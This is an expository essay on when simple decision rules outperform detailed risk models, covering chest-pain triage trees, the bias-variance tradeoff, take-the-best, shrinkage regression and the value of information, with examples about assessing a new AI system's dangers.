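# Simple Rules and Detailed Models for Forecasting Risk When Time and Information Are Limited

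## Simple rules, risk models and the uncertainty they face

People who must judge a danger with little time or data can follow a simple rule, which gives an answer from a few facts, or build a model of how the harm would come about and use it to calculate how likely the harm is. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, and simple rules have sometimes performed better.

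Suppose a team of four at an AI company has two weeks to judge whether a new system could help criminals break into computer networks. The team could use a checklist of three questions. The first is whether the system has broken into a realistic test network without human help. If it has, the team treats it as dangerous and skips the other questions. If it hasn't, the team asks whether it beats the company's previous system on tests of hacking skill. If it doesn't, the team treats it as safe. If it does, the team asks whether outsiders can remove its safeguards, and treats it as dangerous only if they can. Alternatively, the team could estimate how many criminals would try the system, how much more often they would succeed with it and how much damage each success would do, then multiply these numbers. Two weeks might be enough for a first version of this calculation, with several of the numbers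 guessed.

The checklist is a simple rule, or heuristic, which is a stated procedure that uses few pieces of information, deliberately ignores the rest, and produces a forecast or a decision. The calculation is a risk model, which explicitly represents how a harm comes about and combines estimated quantities into a probability or an expected loss. A cue is one piece of information that a rule or model uses. Either method can fail to flag a real danger, which is called a miss, or flag a danger that is not there, which is called a false alarm.

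Measuring how often a method errs requires an out-of-sample test, which uses cases that played no part in fitting the method. The test is needed because a modeller can nearly always adjust a method until it matches the cases in hand. In *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compare an over-adjusted method to a tailored dress that fits its owner perfectly but fits a friend badly.

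### Bounded rationality, risk and small worlds

The standard theory of rational choice in the 1950s assumed a decision maker who knows every option, attaches a value and a probability to every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. The American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that nobody can do this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a chooser who simplifies their picture of the situation until they can compute a choice. One of his examples is a person selling a house, who sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that meets it rather than working out the best price the market could yield. Simon called this satisficing in a companion paper in 1956. The wider view, that people can choose sensibly within limits of knowledge, time and computing power, is called bounded rationality.

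Simon's seller at least knows what an offer is worth. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described a different difficulty, which he called uncertainty, and distinguished it from risk. Under risk, people know the probabilities from the start, as with dice, or can work them out from records, as a fire insurer does. Under uncertainty, the event is too unusual for any record to exist, so people rely on their own estimates, as with an unprecedented business venture. The AI team mostly faces uncertainty, because it may have hundreds of test results but has no record of what happened after many similar systems went on sale.

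In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that people whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency behave as though they had a probability for every outcome and maximised expected utility, even where no frequencies exist. He limited the theory to what he called small worlds, in which one can list every act and consequence beforehand and so "look before you leap". In a large world, where such a list is impossible, one can only "cross the bridge when you come to it". The builders of a risk model create a small world, and the model misleads them when it omits something important.

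### A three-question rule for chest pain

The most retold example of a simple rule comes from emergency medicine. Hagen (1997) pointed out in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that more than half of the patients whom US hospitals admitted with chest pain turned out to have no acute shortage of blood to the heart. Hagen was introducing a study in the same journal issue, Green and Mehr's *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997). At the small rural hospital where Green and Mehr worked on the problem, doctors had to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor for each patient with chest pain. In 1984 and 1985 the doctors sent 97 of 108 patients to the unit. Only 24 of the 108 had a heart attack, so at least 73 of the patients sent to the unit did not have one.

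Green and Mehr hoped to improve admission decisions with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a statistical formula that turns seven yes-or-no findings into a probability of acute heart disease. They printed its results on a pocket card as a table of about 50 probabilities, from 4% to 90%, and for a year they gave residents (doctors in training) the card in alternate weeks. The card made no visible difference. Residents placed 17 of 30 patients (57%) in the unit during weeks with the card and 31 of 59 (53%) during weeks without it. Both figures were far below the old 90%, but the fall had begun before the trial, after Green explained the formula at a departmental conference. In later interviews, the residents could recall the factors, but none could recall the probabilities on the card.

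Perhaps, then, a doctor who knew which factors mattered had no need of the formula. To show that this was possible, Green and Mehr wrote down a rule that such a doctor might follow. Later writers draw it as a fast-and-frugal tree, which is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end in a classification:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a stretch of the trace that shifts when the heart muscle lacks blood? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit and the questions stop.
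2. If no, is chest pain the patient's chief complaint? If it is not, the patient goes to an ordinary bed and the questions stop.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other factor on the list, such as an earlier heart attack or a history of taking nitroglycerin for chest pain? If yes, the patient goes to the unit; if no, to an ordinary bed.

A fast-and-frugal tree with three questions has four exits, whereas a full tree that asks every patient all three has eight. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, break such rules into a search rule (which cue to look at next), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (what to conclude). The stricter definition in *Active learning with human heuristics* also excludes trees with any question that pools several cues. The most famous fast-and-frugal tree does not quite meet that definition, because its third question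 pools several cues.

Comparing the tree with the card shows what a doctor gives up by using the tree. For a patient whose chief complaint is chest pain, who has had a heart attack before and whose electrocardiogram is normal, the tree leads to the unit and the card gives 27%. Without the earlier heart attack, the tree leads to an ordinary bed and the card gives 19%, so the two agree on which patient is worse off. They disagree about a patient who mentions chest pain but came in for something else, has had a heart attack, takes nitroglycerin, and shows altered T waves (a later part of the trace) with a normal ST segment. The card puts this patient at 40% or more, but the tree stops at the second question and assigns an ordinary bed, so nothing further down the tree can change the decision.

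Even so, when Green and Mehr tested the rule against which patients had heart attacks, it did as well as the formula and the residents. Wegwarth and colleagues, Raab and Gigerenzer, and the review *Heuristic decision making in medicine* all later reported that the rule beat the formula, but the original article reported only a tie, which is the safer result to cite. Green and Mehr's comparison used 292 patients, 59 of whom had heart attacks. They proposed the rule in their discussion as an explanation of what the residents might have been doing, and did not run a trial in which doctors used it. They also scored the formula on heart attacks alone, although it predicts a broader class of heart disease.

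The rule's cues also came from the formula, whose developers had considered 57 variables and kept the seven that predicted best. Green and Mehr themselves held that a simple strategy works because it uses the right cues, and finding those cues had first required a large statistical study. The formula was also effective in its own right. McNutt and Selker's *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?* (1988) reports that its use cut coronary care admissions of patients without acute heart disease by 30%. Practice has since settled between the tree and the card. Graichen and Tanner's *Diagnosis of Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) recommends short risk scores such as HEART, which uses five cues.

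### Two claims and three tasks

Advocates of simple rules make two claims that are easy to confuse: that a simple rule saves effort but loses some accuracy, and that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex method. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

A second medical case in Wegwarth and colleagues supports the modest claim. Doctors treating children with pneumonia want to know whether the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* is the likely cause, because that determines which antibiotic to use. A points system derived from a regression correctly identified 75% of the *Mycoplasma* cases. A tree with two questions (is the child older than three, and has the fever lasted more than two days?) identified 72% and is easy to remember. Whether the simpler rule is worth the lost accuracy depends on the resources the extra analysis requires, a trade-off studied in the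 theory of resource rationality. The heart-attack tree, by its developers' own figures, reduced effort with no measured loss of accuracy.

Ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a contest in which a strategy called take-the-best predicted more accurately than a neural network on most of 20 decision problems. Take-the-best compares two options by checking cues in order of reliability and deciding on the first one that distinguishes them. The statistical explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance, in which a flexible method has less bias but can mistake accidents of its data for patterns. Only tests on new data can support this claim, because extra information never worsens the fit to the data a method was fitted on.

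It also matters what the rule is for. Estimating a quantity, classifying a case and choosing an action are separate tasks. The card estimates a quantity, such as 27%. The tree sorts patients into high and low risk. Neither settles what the doctor should do until somebody has weighed a miss against a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill, *M* the harm of leaving an ill patient in an ordinary bed, and *F* the harm of sending a healthy one to the unit. The unit is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

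*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 25%, so the patient at 27% goes to the unit and the patient at 19% does not, which matches the tree's decisions. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 9%, and every patient who reports chest pain belongs in the unit, because the card gives each of them a risk of at least 10%. With that weighting, the hospital's old habit of admitting nearly everyone looks much less foolish. *Heuristic decision making in medicine* attributes the habit to doctors' fear of lawsuits, which punish misses far more than false alarms.

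A tree also contains such weights, though nobody has to write them down. In *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees*, a tree with four cues caught 84% of the patients who became delirious after surgery but raised a false alarm for 54% of those who did not. These figures may overstate the tree's accuracy because they come from the same 394 patients the researchers used to build it. That balance might suit a hospital that worries most about missing cases, but not one that is short of nurses. Similarly, the AI team's checklist could sort systems well without helping an insurer who wants to know the expected loss.

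### What the schools disagree about

From the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people judge probabilities without aids, and found that they make systematic errors. For instance, people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a much-reported accident seems likelier than it is. Kahneman and Tversky took the laws of probability and the theory of expected utility as the standard of good reasoning and measured departures from it. They did not say that mental shortcuts usually fail, and even critics such as Wegwarth and colleagues grant that the two at first thought shortcuts mostly led to good decisions.

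The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject the standard itself. In their view, which they call ecological rationality, a strategy is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which people use it, and they judge it by its success in the world, such as a quick and correct diagnosis. They took the idea from Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. This means that a rule can work well in one environment and badly in another. Raab and Gigerenzer report that betting on the tennis player whose name one recognises predicted Wimbledon winners better than the official rankings did. But recognition is a poor guide to how common a disease is, because students in Germany recognise cholera and leprosy, which have almost vanished there. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer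 (2025), in *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, therefore set out when such rules do well and when they do badly.

The two sides of this debate are partly discussing different things. Kahneman and Tversky mostly studied mental shortcuts that people take without noticing, while a checklist is a tool that someone designed and can test. Evidence that intuition is biased is therefore not direct evidence against a written rule.

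Decision analysts, who apply expected-utility theory to practical choices, hold a third position. They treat a rule as a substitute for a calculation. In their view, the inequality above gives the right cut-off and the tree approximates it, so the only question is how much the approximation loses and whether the time saved makes up for the loss. If a tree beats a formula on new cases, an analyst will say that somebody estimated the formula badly, and that a calculation that allowed for the limited data would do at least as well. Gigerenzer's side replies that nobody can write down that better calculation in a large world. The two sides disagree mainly on this point, and the heart-attack study cannot settle it.

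The word "uncertainty" is ambiguous here. Raab and Gigerenzer use it for any situation in which people do not know all the alternatives, consequences or probabilities, and they count medicine as a clear example. By Knight's test, however, chest pain looks rather like risk, because doctors know the possible outcomes and hospital records supply the frequencies used to build the formula. If a simple rule matches the formula there, that does not show the rule would work where no records exist.

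Other work in the same school draws the line between risk and uncertainty differently. Peter Todd and Gigerenzer wrote in 2012 that uncertainty belongs to the mind and its environment together, so it includes both the unpredictability of the world and the limits of what the observer has seen. A new AI system might then be a matter of risk for a laboratory with years of usage logs and of uncertainty for a regulator that has only a press release. Strict followers of Savage would reject the distinction, since they hold that a consistent person can put a probability on anything. If uncertainty lay wholly in the hazard, a regulator could decide once, for each kind of hazard, whether to rely on a rule or a model. But if it depends partly on the observer, the answer can differ between two offices looking at the same system, and can change as their records grow.

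## Why ignoring information can reduce forecasting error

A rule that ignores most of its cues can forecast better than a method that uses them all if the fuller method's estimation errors outweigh the value of the relevant information the rule leaves out. A method that uses more information usually has more quantities to estimate, all from the same limited set of noisy cases.

### Bias, variance and noise

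Statisticians split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain the parts of forecasting error using London's mean daily temperatures in 2000, which rose unevenly until summer and then fell unevenly. Suppose someone fits a polynomial curve to the temperatures of 30 randomly chosen days and uses it to predict the other days. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, one of degree 2 has a single turn, and each further degree allows one more turn. A degree-12 polynomial has 13 adjustable numbers and can follow fluctuations from month to month.

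Each added degree improves the polynomial's fit to the 30 known days. The error on the other days falls at first and then rises, and it is lowest at degree 4. A straight line can't follow the seasons, while a degree-12 curve also fits peculiarities of the 30 days in the sample.

Separating bias from variance requires knowing the true pattern, which nobody knows for London. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invent a place whose true temperature curve is a polynomial of degree 3, and add random error to 30 readings from it. They explain the calculation in more detail in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*. They draw many samples of 30 days, fit a curve of a given degree to each, and average the fitted curves. Bias is the gap between this average curve and the true one. Variance is the scatter of the individual curves around their average, and noise is the random error in the readings,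 which no method can remove.

In the invented place, curves of degree 3 and above have no bias, and degree 3 predicts best because it has the least variance among them. A degree-2 curve is biased because it cannot take the true shape, but it still predicts better than an unbiased degree-10 curve. The degree-10 curve is right on average over many samples, but a forecaster has only one sample, and the curve fitted to it may be far off.

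### How many cases a model needs

A short calculation shows when the trade favours the rule. Take a linear regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose it has *k* weights to estimate from *n* past cases. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. The average of *n* noisy readings has a squared error of σ²/*n*, and each estimated weight contributes roughly one error of that size to the forecast. A regression that contains the right cues therefore adds about *k*σ²/*n* to the unavoidable noise. A rule whose weights someone fixed in advance has nothing to estimate, so it has no variance and adds only its squared bias, *b*². The rule forecasts better when

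*b*² < *k*σ²/*n*, or equivalently *n* < *k*σ²/*b*².

With ten weights, a noise variance of 1 and a squared bias of 0.1 for the rule, the two methods are equally accurate at 100 cases. With 50 cases, the regression adds 0.2 to the error and the rule adds 0.1, so the rule is more accurate. With 200 cases, the regression adds only 0.05 and is more accurate. The approximation understates the regression's error when cases are few, so in practice the regression tends to need slightly more than 100 cases to match the rule. Noise adds 1 to the error of both methods, so the difference in total error is modest. At 50 cases, the total is 1.2 for the regression and 1.1 for the rule.

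The crossing point depends on the number of weights, the variance of the noise and the bias of the rule. Using twenty weights instead of ten would raise it to 200 cases, as would doubling the variance of the noise. A worse rule, with a squared bias of 0.5, would lower it to 20 cases. A simple rule therefore forecasts better only when it is roughly right and the data are too few or too noisy to improve on it.

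Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth identified similar conditions in 1975 for equal weighting, or tallying, in which the forecaster counts the cues in favour of each option. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary, tallying does well against regression when the cues account for at most half of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated. Correlation matters because separate weights are hard to estimate for two cues that nearly always agree, and the forecast hardly depends on how the weight is divided between them. In the worked example, the two methods also have equal error at ten cases per weight, but only because of the numbers chosen for it.

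### Take-the-best

The decomposition holds exactly for squared errors in numerical estimates. Many contests between rules and models have instead involved judging which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Bias and variance both cause mistakes there too, but their contributions no longer add up exactly. Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, answers such questions using only the most valid yes-or-no cue on which the two options differ. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct inferences it yields among pairs that differ on it. One cue that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used for German cities was whether the city had a football team in the top league. If the city with the team is larger in 80 of 100 pairs in which exactly one city has a team, the cue's validity is 0.8. Suppose that being the national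 capital is the most valid cue and having a team is the next. If neither city is the capital, the forecaster checks which has a team. If only one does, the forecaster picks that city as the larger without looking at the remaining cues, even if all of them favour the other city.

Take-the-best requires some fitting, because the forecaster must learn the order of the cues from past cases, but it ignores the overlap between cues. For example, once a forecaster knows that neither city is the capital, the football cue may be more or less informative than it was at the start. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested the effect of ignoring this overlap with a "greedy" version of the rule, which recalculates the validity of each cue given the cues already checked and is otherwise identical. The greedy version is provably better at fitting known data. On the German cities, however, it predicted worse than plain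 take-the-best, and its accuracy fell to about the level of the more elaborate learning algorithms in the same comparison.

That result does not hold everywhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which they could calculate bias and variance. Take-the-best beat the greedy version in the first, where every cue was always right when it separated the options and the cues differed only in how often they did so. The greedy version won in the second, where the cues were uncorrelated and their validities fell steeply from first to last. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and variance explained nearly all of the difference in both. Matching the structure of its environment therefore does not guarantee that a simple rule will predict well. Take-the-best matched the second environment perfectly but lost because its ordering of the cues depended more on which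 cases happened to be in the sample.

### When one cue is enough

A rule that stops early still needs low bias. The bias from ignoring cues depends on how often those cues would have changed the rule's answer. Theorists have identified several conditions under which they would seldom or never change it, in each case comparing the rule with a linear rule that weights all the cues.

The simplest case is dominance, where one option is at least as good as another on every cue and better on at least one. Any method that uses each cue in the right direction will then choose the dominant option, whatever weights it gives the cues.

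Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition than simple dominance, so it is more common. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, studied it for options with yes-or-no attributes. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates it with two piles of US coins. The first pile has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1 of the same coins. The first pile does not simply dominate, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals, counted from the most valuable coin down, are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9 for the second. Someone who knows only the order of the coins' values can therefore be sure that the first pile is worth more. Comparing only the dollar coins or counting all coins as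 equal gives the same answer. In general, when one option cumulatively dominates, the linear rule, the first-cue rule and equal weighting all agree, except that equal weighting sometimes produces a tie.

The remaining condition is that the weights are non-compensatory, meaning that each is larger than the sum of all those after it, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With yes-or-no cues, later cues then cannot overturn the first one that separates the options, even combined, so a forecaster can stop there without losing accuracy. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first.

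Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon gave a related condition based on validities. A validity *v* corresponds to odds of *v*/(1 − *v*). If the cues are independent once the true answer is given, the odds of cues that agree multiply, and take-the-best is optimal when the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all later ones. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of 9, 2.3 and 1.5. The last two multiply to 3.5, which is less than 9, so the first cue should decide even when the other two disagree with it. Validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 give odds of 4, 3 and 2.3, so the two weaker cues together (7) outweigh the first (4).

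Şimşek checked how often such conditions arise in practice, using 51 data sets from fields including medicine, business, ecology and sport. The study's linear rule came from a regression that limits the size of its weights to prevent overfitting. Şimşek ran the analysis on the original data, then again after converting each numerical cue to a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median. The figures are average shares of all pairs, and the first two rows include pairs that tie.

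| | Original data | Yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates | 25% | 51% |
| One option cumulatively dominates | 58% | 87% |
| The first cue that differs gives the linear rule's choice | 83% | 93% |

Non-compensatory weights were much rarer. On average, only 17% of the linear models fitted to the yes-or-no data had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet the first cue alone led to the same choice as the linear rule in 93% of pairs. Non-compensatory weights guarantee this agreement for every possible pair, but in real pairs the later cues seldom all oppose the first.

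These results suggest that the bias of one-cue rules is often small, with two qualifications. First, Şimşek took the direction and order of the cues from the fitted linear rule, so the figures show what a simple rule could achieve if it were given the right order. Second, splitting the cues at the median discarded information before the comparison. The linear rule chose correctly in 79% of pairs with the original data but in only 74% with the yes-or-no version, so the near-perfect agreement in the second column is with a less accurate linear rule.

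### Shrinking estimates instead of discarding them

So far the choice has been between a rule that ignores the data on the cues' weights and a regression that relies on them completely. The decision analysts objected that a better calculation would match the rule, and Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*.

Their starting point is ridge regression, a standard technique that chooses weights to minimise

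(squared error on known cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and makes them less sensitive to the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty represents a prior belief that the weights are probably small, and a larger θ represents a stronger belief. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows the direction of each cue, then let the prior become infinitely strong. All the weights shrink to zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. A comparison of two options depends only on those ratios, so the result is tallying. With a different family of priors, they obtain take-the-best in the same way. Each rule is therefore the extreme case in a range of models that begins at or near ordinary regression, and a forecaster can use any model in that range.

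Parpart and colleagues tested the scale between tallying and regression on the 20 data sets where simple rules had most famously beaten regression. The most accurate point lay between the two ends in every data set and at every sample size. Surprisingly, regression also beat tallying in these runs, because it was given the direction of every cue. When both methods had to learn the directions from the data, tallying regained its advantage. Much of the error in small-sample regression therefore comes from sometimes giving a useful cue a weight with the wrong sign. Parpart and colleagues conclude that discarding information is never the best policy, and that simple rules succeed because they approximate a sensible prior.

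In the example with ten weights, a forecaster can do better than either forecast alone by averaging the two, giving the regression a share *s* and the rule 1 − *s*. If the regression alone adds an error of *V* = *k*σ²/*n* and the rule alone adds *b*², the average adds *s*²*V* + (1 − *s*)²*b*². This is smallest when *s* = *b*²/(*b*² + *V*), where it is always below both *V* and *b*².

| Past cases | Regression | Rule | Best blend | Half-and-half blend |
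|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

At 100 cases the blend halves the added error of either method. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) describes a more refined version, in which the penalty pulls the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best instead of towards zero.

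But the best blend depends on *b*², and a forecaster does not know how biased the rule is. With 20 cases, even the ideal blend improves on the rule by only a sixth, and a half-and-half blend does worse than the rule alone. The same problem arises in the 20 data sets. Parpart and colleagues found that accuracy on new cases peaked when the prior was of intermediate strength, but a forecaster has to choose the strength before the new cases arrive.

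The ecological-rationality school had anticipated much of this. In *The bias bias* (2015), Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that researchers worry too much about whether a model can represent the truth and too little about variance. They do not claim that simple models always win, and they recommend testing simple and complex models against each other. Years earlier, they had also cited ridge regression as a respectable method that accepts some bias in return for less variance. The two camps therefore hardly differ on the statistics, but they disagree about the prior. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian forecaster is sure to benefit from more information only if the model is correctly specified. Brighton and Gigerenzer think that in a large world the model often cannot be correctly specified, so a forecaster who optimises must "knowingly optimize a misspecified criterion".

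Şimşek set the regression's degree of shrinkage by testing it on held-out data, as a real forecaster could. Shrinkage raised average accuracy by about 1% on the original data and 0.5% on the yes-or-no version, though by as much as 19% in one instance. Those regressions were trained on nearly all the available cases, and the benefit should be larger where data are scarcer. Parpart and colleagues seem right that a rule which ignores the data is not the best method in principle. A forecaster with a few hundred cases can find a suitable degree of shrinkage and should use it. With 20 cases, there is little data for tuning shrinkage, and a fixed rule with well-chosen cues loses very little accuracy.

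### When further inference is counterproductive

Both camps attribute the harm from extra information entirely to bad estimation. In the preprint *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) goes further, arguing that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should sometimes stop after a few cues when it is uncertain how reliable its own evidence is. Bogdan calls this condition meta-uncertainty.

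The argument relies on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks the course of action with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that combines several penalties and benefits. In Bogdan's version, each new cue affects the score in two ways. The agent learns something about the world, a benefit that shrinks with each cue. The agent also becomes more committed to a view of how reliable its evidence is, which Bogdan counts as a penalty. If the agent is uncertain enough about that reliability, the penalty exceeds the benefit after a finite number of cues and the agent should stop. Under a further condition on the cues, the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best.

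The second effect is the weak point. Bogdan grants that ordinary Bayesian models with uncertain reliability do not generally lead to early stopping, and that the result depends on penalizing commitment. A forecaster scored only on accuracy faces no such penalty. The theorem therefore shows that stopping early is best by the standard of expected free energy, not that it makes forecasts more accurate. The range of settings in which early stopping is optimal can also be tiny. In a simplified model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was optimal in 40 of the 1,875 combinations of settings Bogdan tried. These were mostly cases in which the first cue was almost perfect and the others were little better than a coin toss. In such cases the first cue carries at least 99% of the available information, so stopping there is harmless under almost any theory. Bogdan expects a wider range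 in a second model with continuous quantities.

Bogdan also ran an experiment on language models, using the length of the written reasoning before an answer as a proxy for the number of cues. Seven models answered 45 questions five times at each of five reasoning lengths, for a total of 7,875 responses. Some questions had definite answers. Others were uncertain, including one-off forecasts, invented scenarios and open dilemmas such as how to allocate a single ventilator between two patients. As Bogdan had predicted in a preregistration, longer reasoning reduced accuracy on the uncertain questions. The fall was about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26), and there was no such fall on the matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

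This is reasonable evidence that more deliberation can make answers worse, at least for some models. It only weakly supports the theorem, because long reasoning could go wrong for many reasons unrelated to the downsides of commitment. Accuracy is also hard to measure for a question like the one about the ventilator, because the result depends heavily on which answers the scorer accepts as good.

### Same source, many cases

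Bias and variance describe repeated samples from a single source, and the argument for ignoring information assumes that future cases will come from that source too. The London example almost guarantees this, because the curves were tested on other days in the same year. They filled gaps between known readings and did not forecast the next year. Extending the winning degree-4 curve into the next year would soon give absurd temperatures, because a polynomial that is rising or falling at the edge of its data keeps going in that direction. A cruder forecast, that each day will be about as warm as the same date last year, would do far better.

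More data from before the world changed will shrink the term *k*σ²/*n*, but not the error caused by the change. A fixed rule is not automatically protected either, because the cues it relies on may stop being predictive. *Cognitive success* (2014) credits David Hume with the finding that no method of induction is reliable in every environment, or even the best one available in each, and later mathematical work has supported it. The usual response is to adapt the method to the environment, but this requires some knowledge of it, and people who face a new kind of hazard have very little.

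The argument also measures error as an average. If a rule makes 250 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons and a model makes 260, the rule is the better forecaster by this measure, regardless of which comparisons it got wrong. But if one of the rule's mistakes was to call a dangerous system safe, and all of the model's were harmless, most people would rather have used the model. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few such mistakes can outweigh all the others, and a sample of ordinary size may not contain any.

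## When more analysis is worth its cost

Whether a forecasting method is worth using depends on its accuracy, the time and money it takes, and what people use the forecasts for. A model that halves a team's forecasting error is of no use if the team would have made the same choice anyway, and it may not be worth building if that takes six months. Decision analysts have a method for estimating the monetary value of an analysis before anyone carries it out.

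### What information is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. It thinks the cost of the work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (say, in millions of dollars), and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

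Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknown numbers before the company bids. The value of the information is the expected profit from bidding after the answer minus the expected profit from bidding now. Knowing its own cost would be worth only 1/96 to the company, whereas knowing the lowest rival bid would be worth 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but a company that knows the lowest rival bid can bid just below it, or stay out if it is too low, while a company that knows only its own cost still has to guess what bid will win.

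No one can learn more from a study than from a clairvoyant who knows the answer to the same question, so the study is worth at most what a decision maker would pay the clairvoyant.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who receives it can ignore it and choose as before, so they expect no loss, and they expect a gain if at least one possible result would change their choice. The proof assumes that they know how to interpret each result, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that extra cues can make forecasts worse when data are scarce. The theorem can fail for people who give only a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 10%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows this for the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide, though the result depends on how one analyses a series of decisions.

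### What thinking is worth

Sometimes a team already has the data but hasn't worked out what follows from them. Further calculation then helps people and computers, although it wouldn't help an ideal reasoner, who would already have drawn every conclusion from the data.

In a 1968 article in the same collection, James Matheson valued analysis the way Howard valued information. Suppose a full study is equally likely to estimate the bidding company's average cost at 1/3 or 2/3. The company would then bid about 1.17 or 1.33 instead of 1.25, and its expected profit would rise from 0.2813 to 0.2847. That gain is a third of what the company would get from knowing its cost exactly. Matheson applied the same reasoning to Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random cases from a model. The best number of draws is the number that maximizes expected profit after subtracting the cost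 of the draws.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in *Do the Right Thing* (1991) for programs that must decide when to stop calculating and act. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action that follows, minus the loss caused by the delay. Liu (1999) writes in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, that a computation is not worth doing if the delay loses more than the computation gains or if the computation cannot make a difference.

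This implies a stopping rule under which analysis continues as long as the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the further work. Applying the rule one step at a time can end an analysis too early, because some pieces of information are worth more together than separately. In Howard's problem, knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The difference is much larger in the following example.

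### When a study can change the decision

Suppose the AI team must now decide whether its company should release the new system with extra safeguards. The safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a harm *H*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. With the safeguards the company loses *C* for certain, and without them its expected loss is *pH*. It should use them when *pH* is greater than *C*, which is to say when

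*p* > *C*/*H*.

This is another form of the cut-off from the chest-pain example. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss costs the company *H* minus the *C* it saved on safeguards.

Suppose a company can spend $30 million on safeguards against a harm that would cost $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening. The chance of harm is above the 3% cut-off, so the company should use the safeguards. Going without them would mean an expected loss of $50 million.

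The team could first run a study that detects 80% of dangerous systems and falsely flags 20% of safe ones. The chance that the study flags the system is 23%, made up of 4% for a correct flag (80% of 5%) and 19% for a false one (20% of 95%). A flagged system has a 4/23, or about 17%, chance of being dangerous, so the company would keep the safeguards. The chance that the study clears the system is 77%, including 1% for a missed danger. A cleared system has a 1/77, or 1.3%, chance of being dangerous, which is below the cut-off, so the company would drop the safeguards.

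With the study, the company expects to spend $6.9 million on safeguards (23% of $30 million) and to lose $10 million to missed dangers (1% of $1 billion). The total is $16.9 million instead of $30 million, so the company should pay up to $13.1 million for the study.

If the harm is $10 billion, the same study is worth nothing, because the company would keep the safeguards whatever the result. The cut-off falls to 0.3%, and a system that the study clears still has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. The table shows the value of the study for a range of harms, with the chance of harm and the cost of the safeguards unchanged.

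| Harm ($ million) | Cut-off | Best choice without a study | Value of the study ($ million) | Value of perfect information ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | No safeguards | 0 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 10% | No safeguards | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| 600 | 5% | Either | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| 1,000 | 3% | Safeguards | 13.1 | 28.5 |
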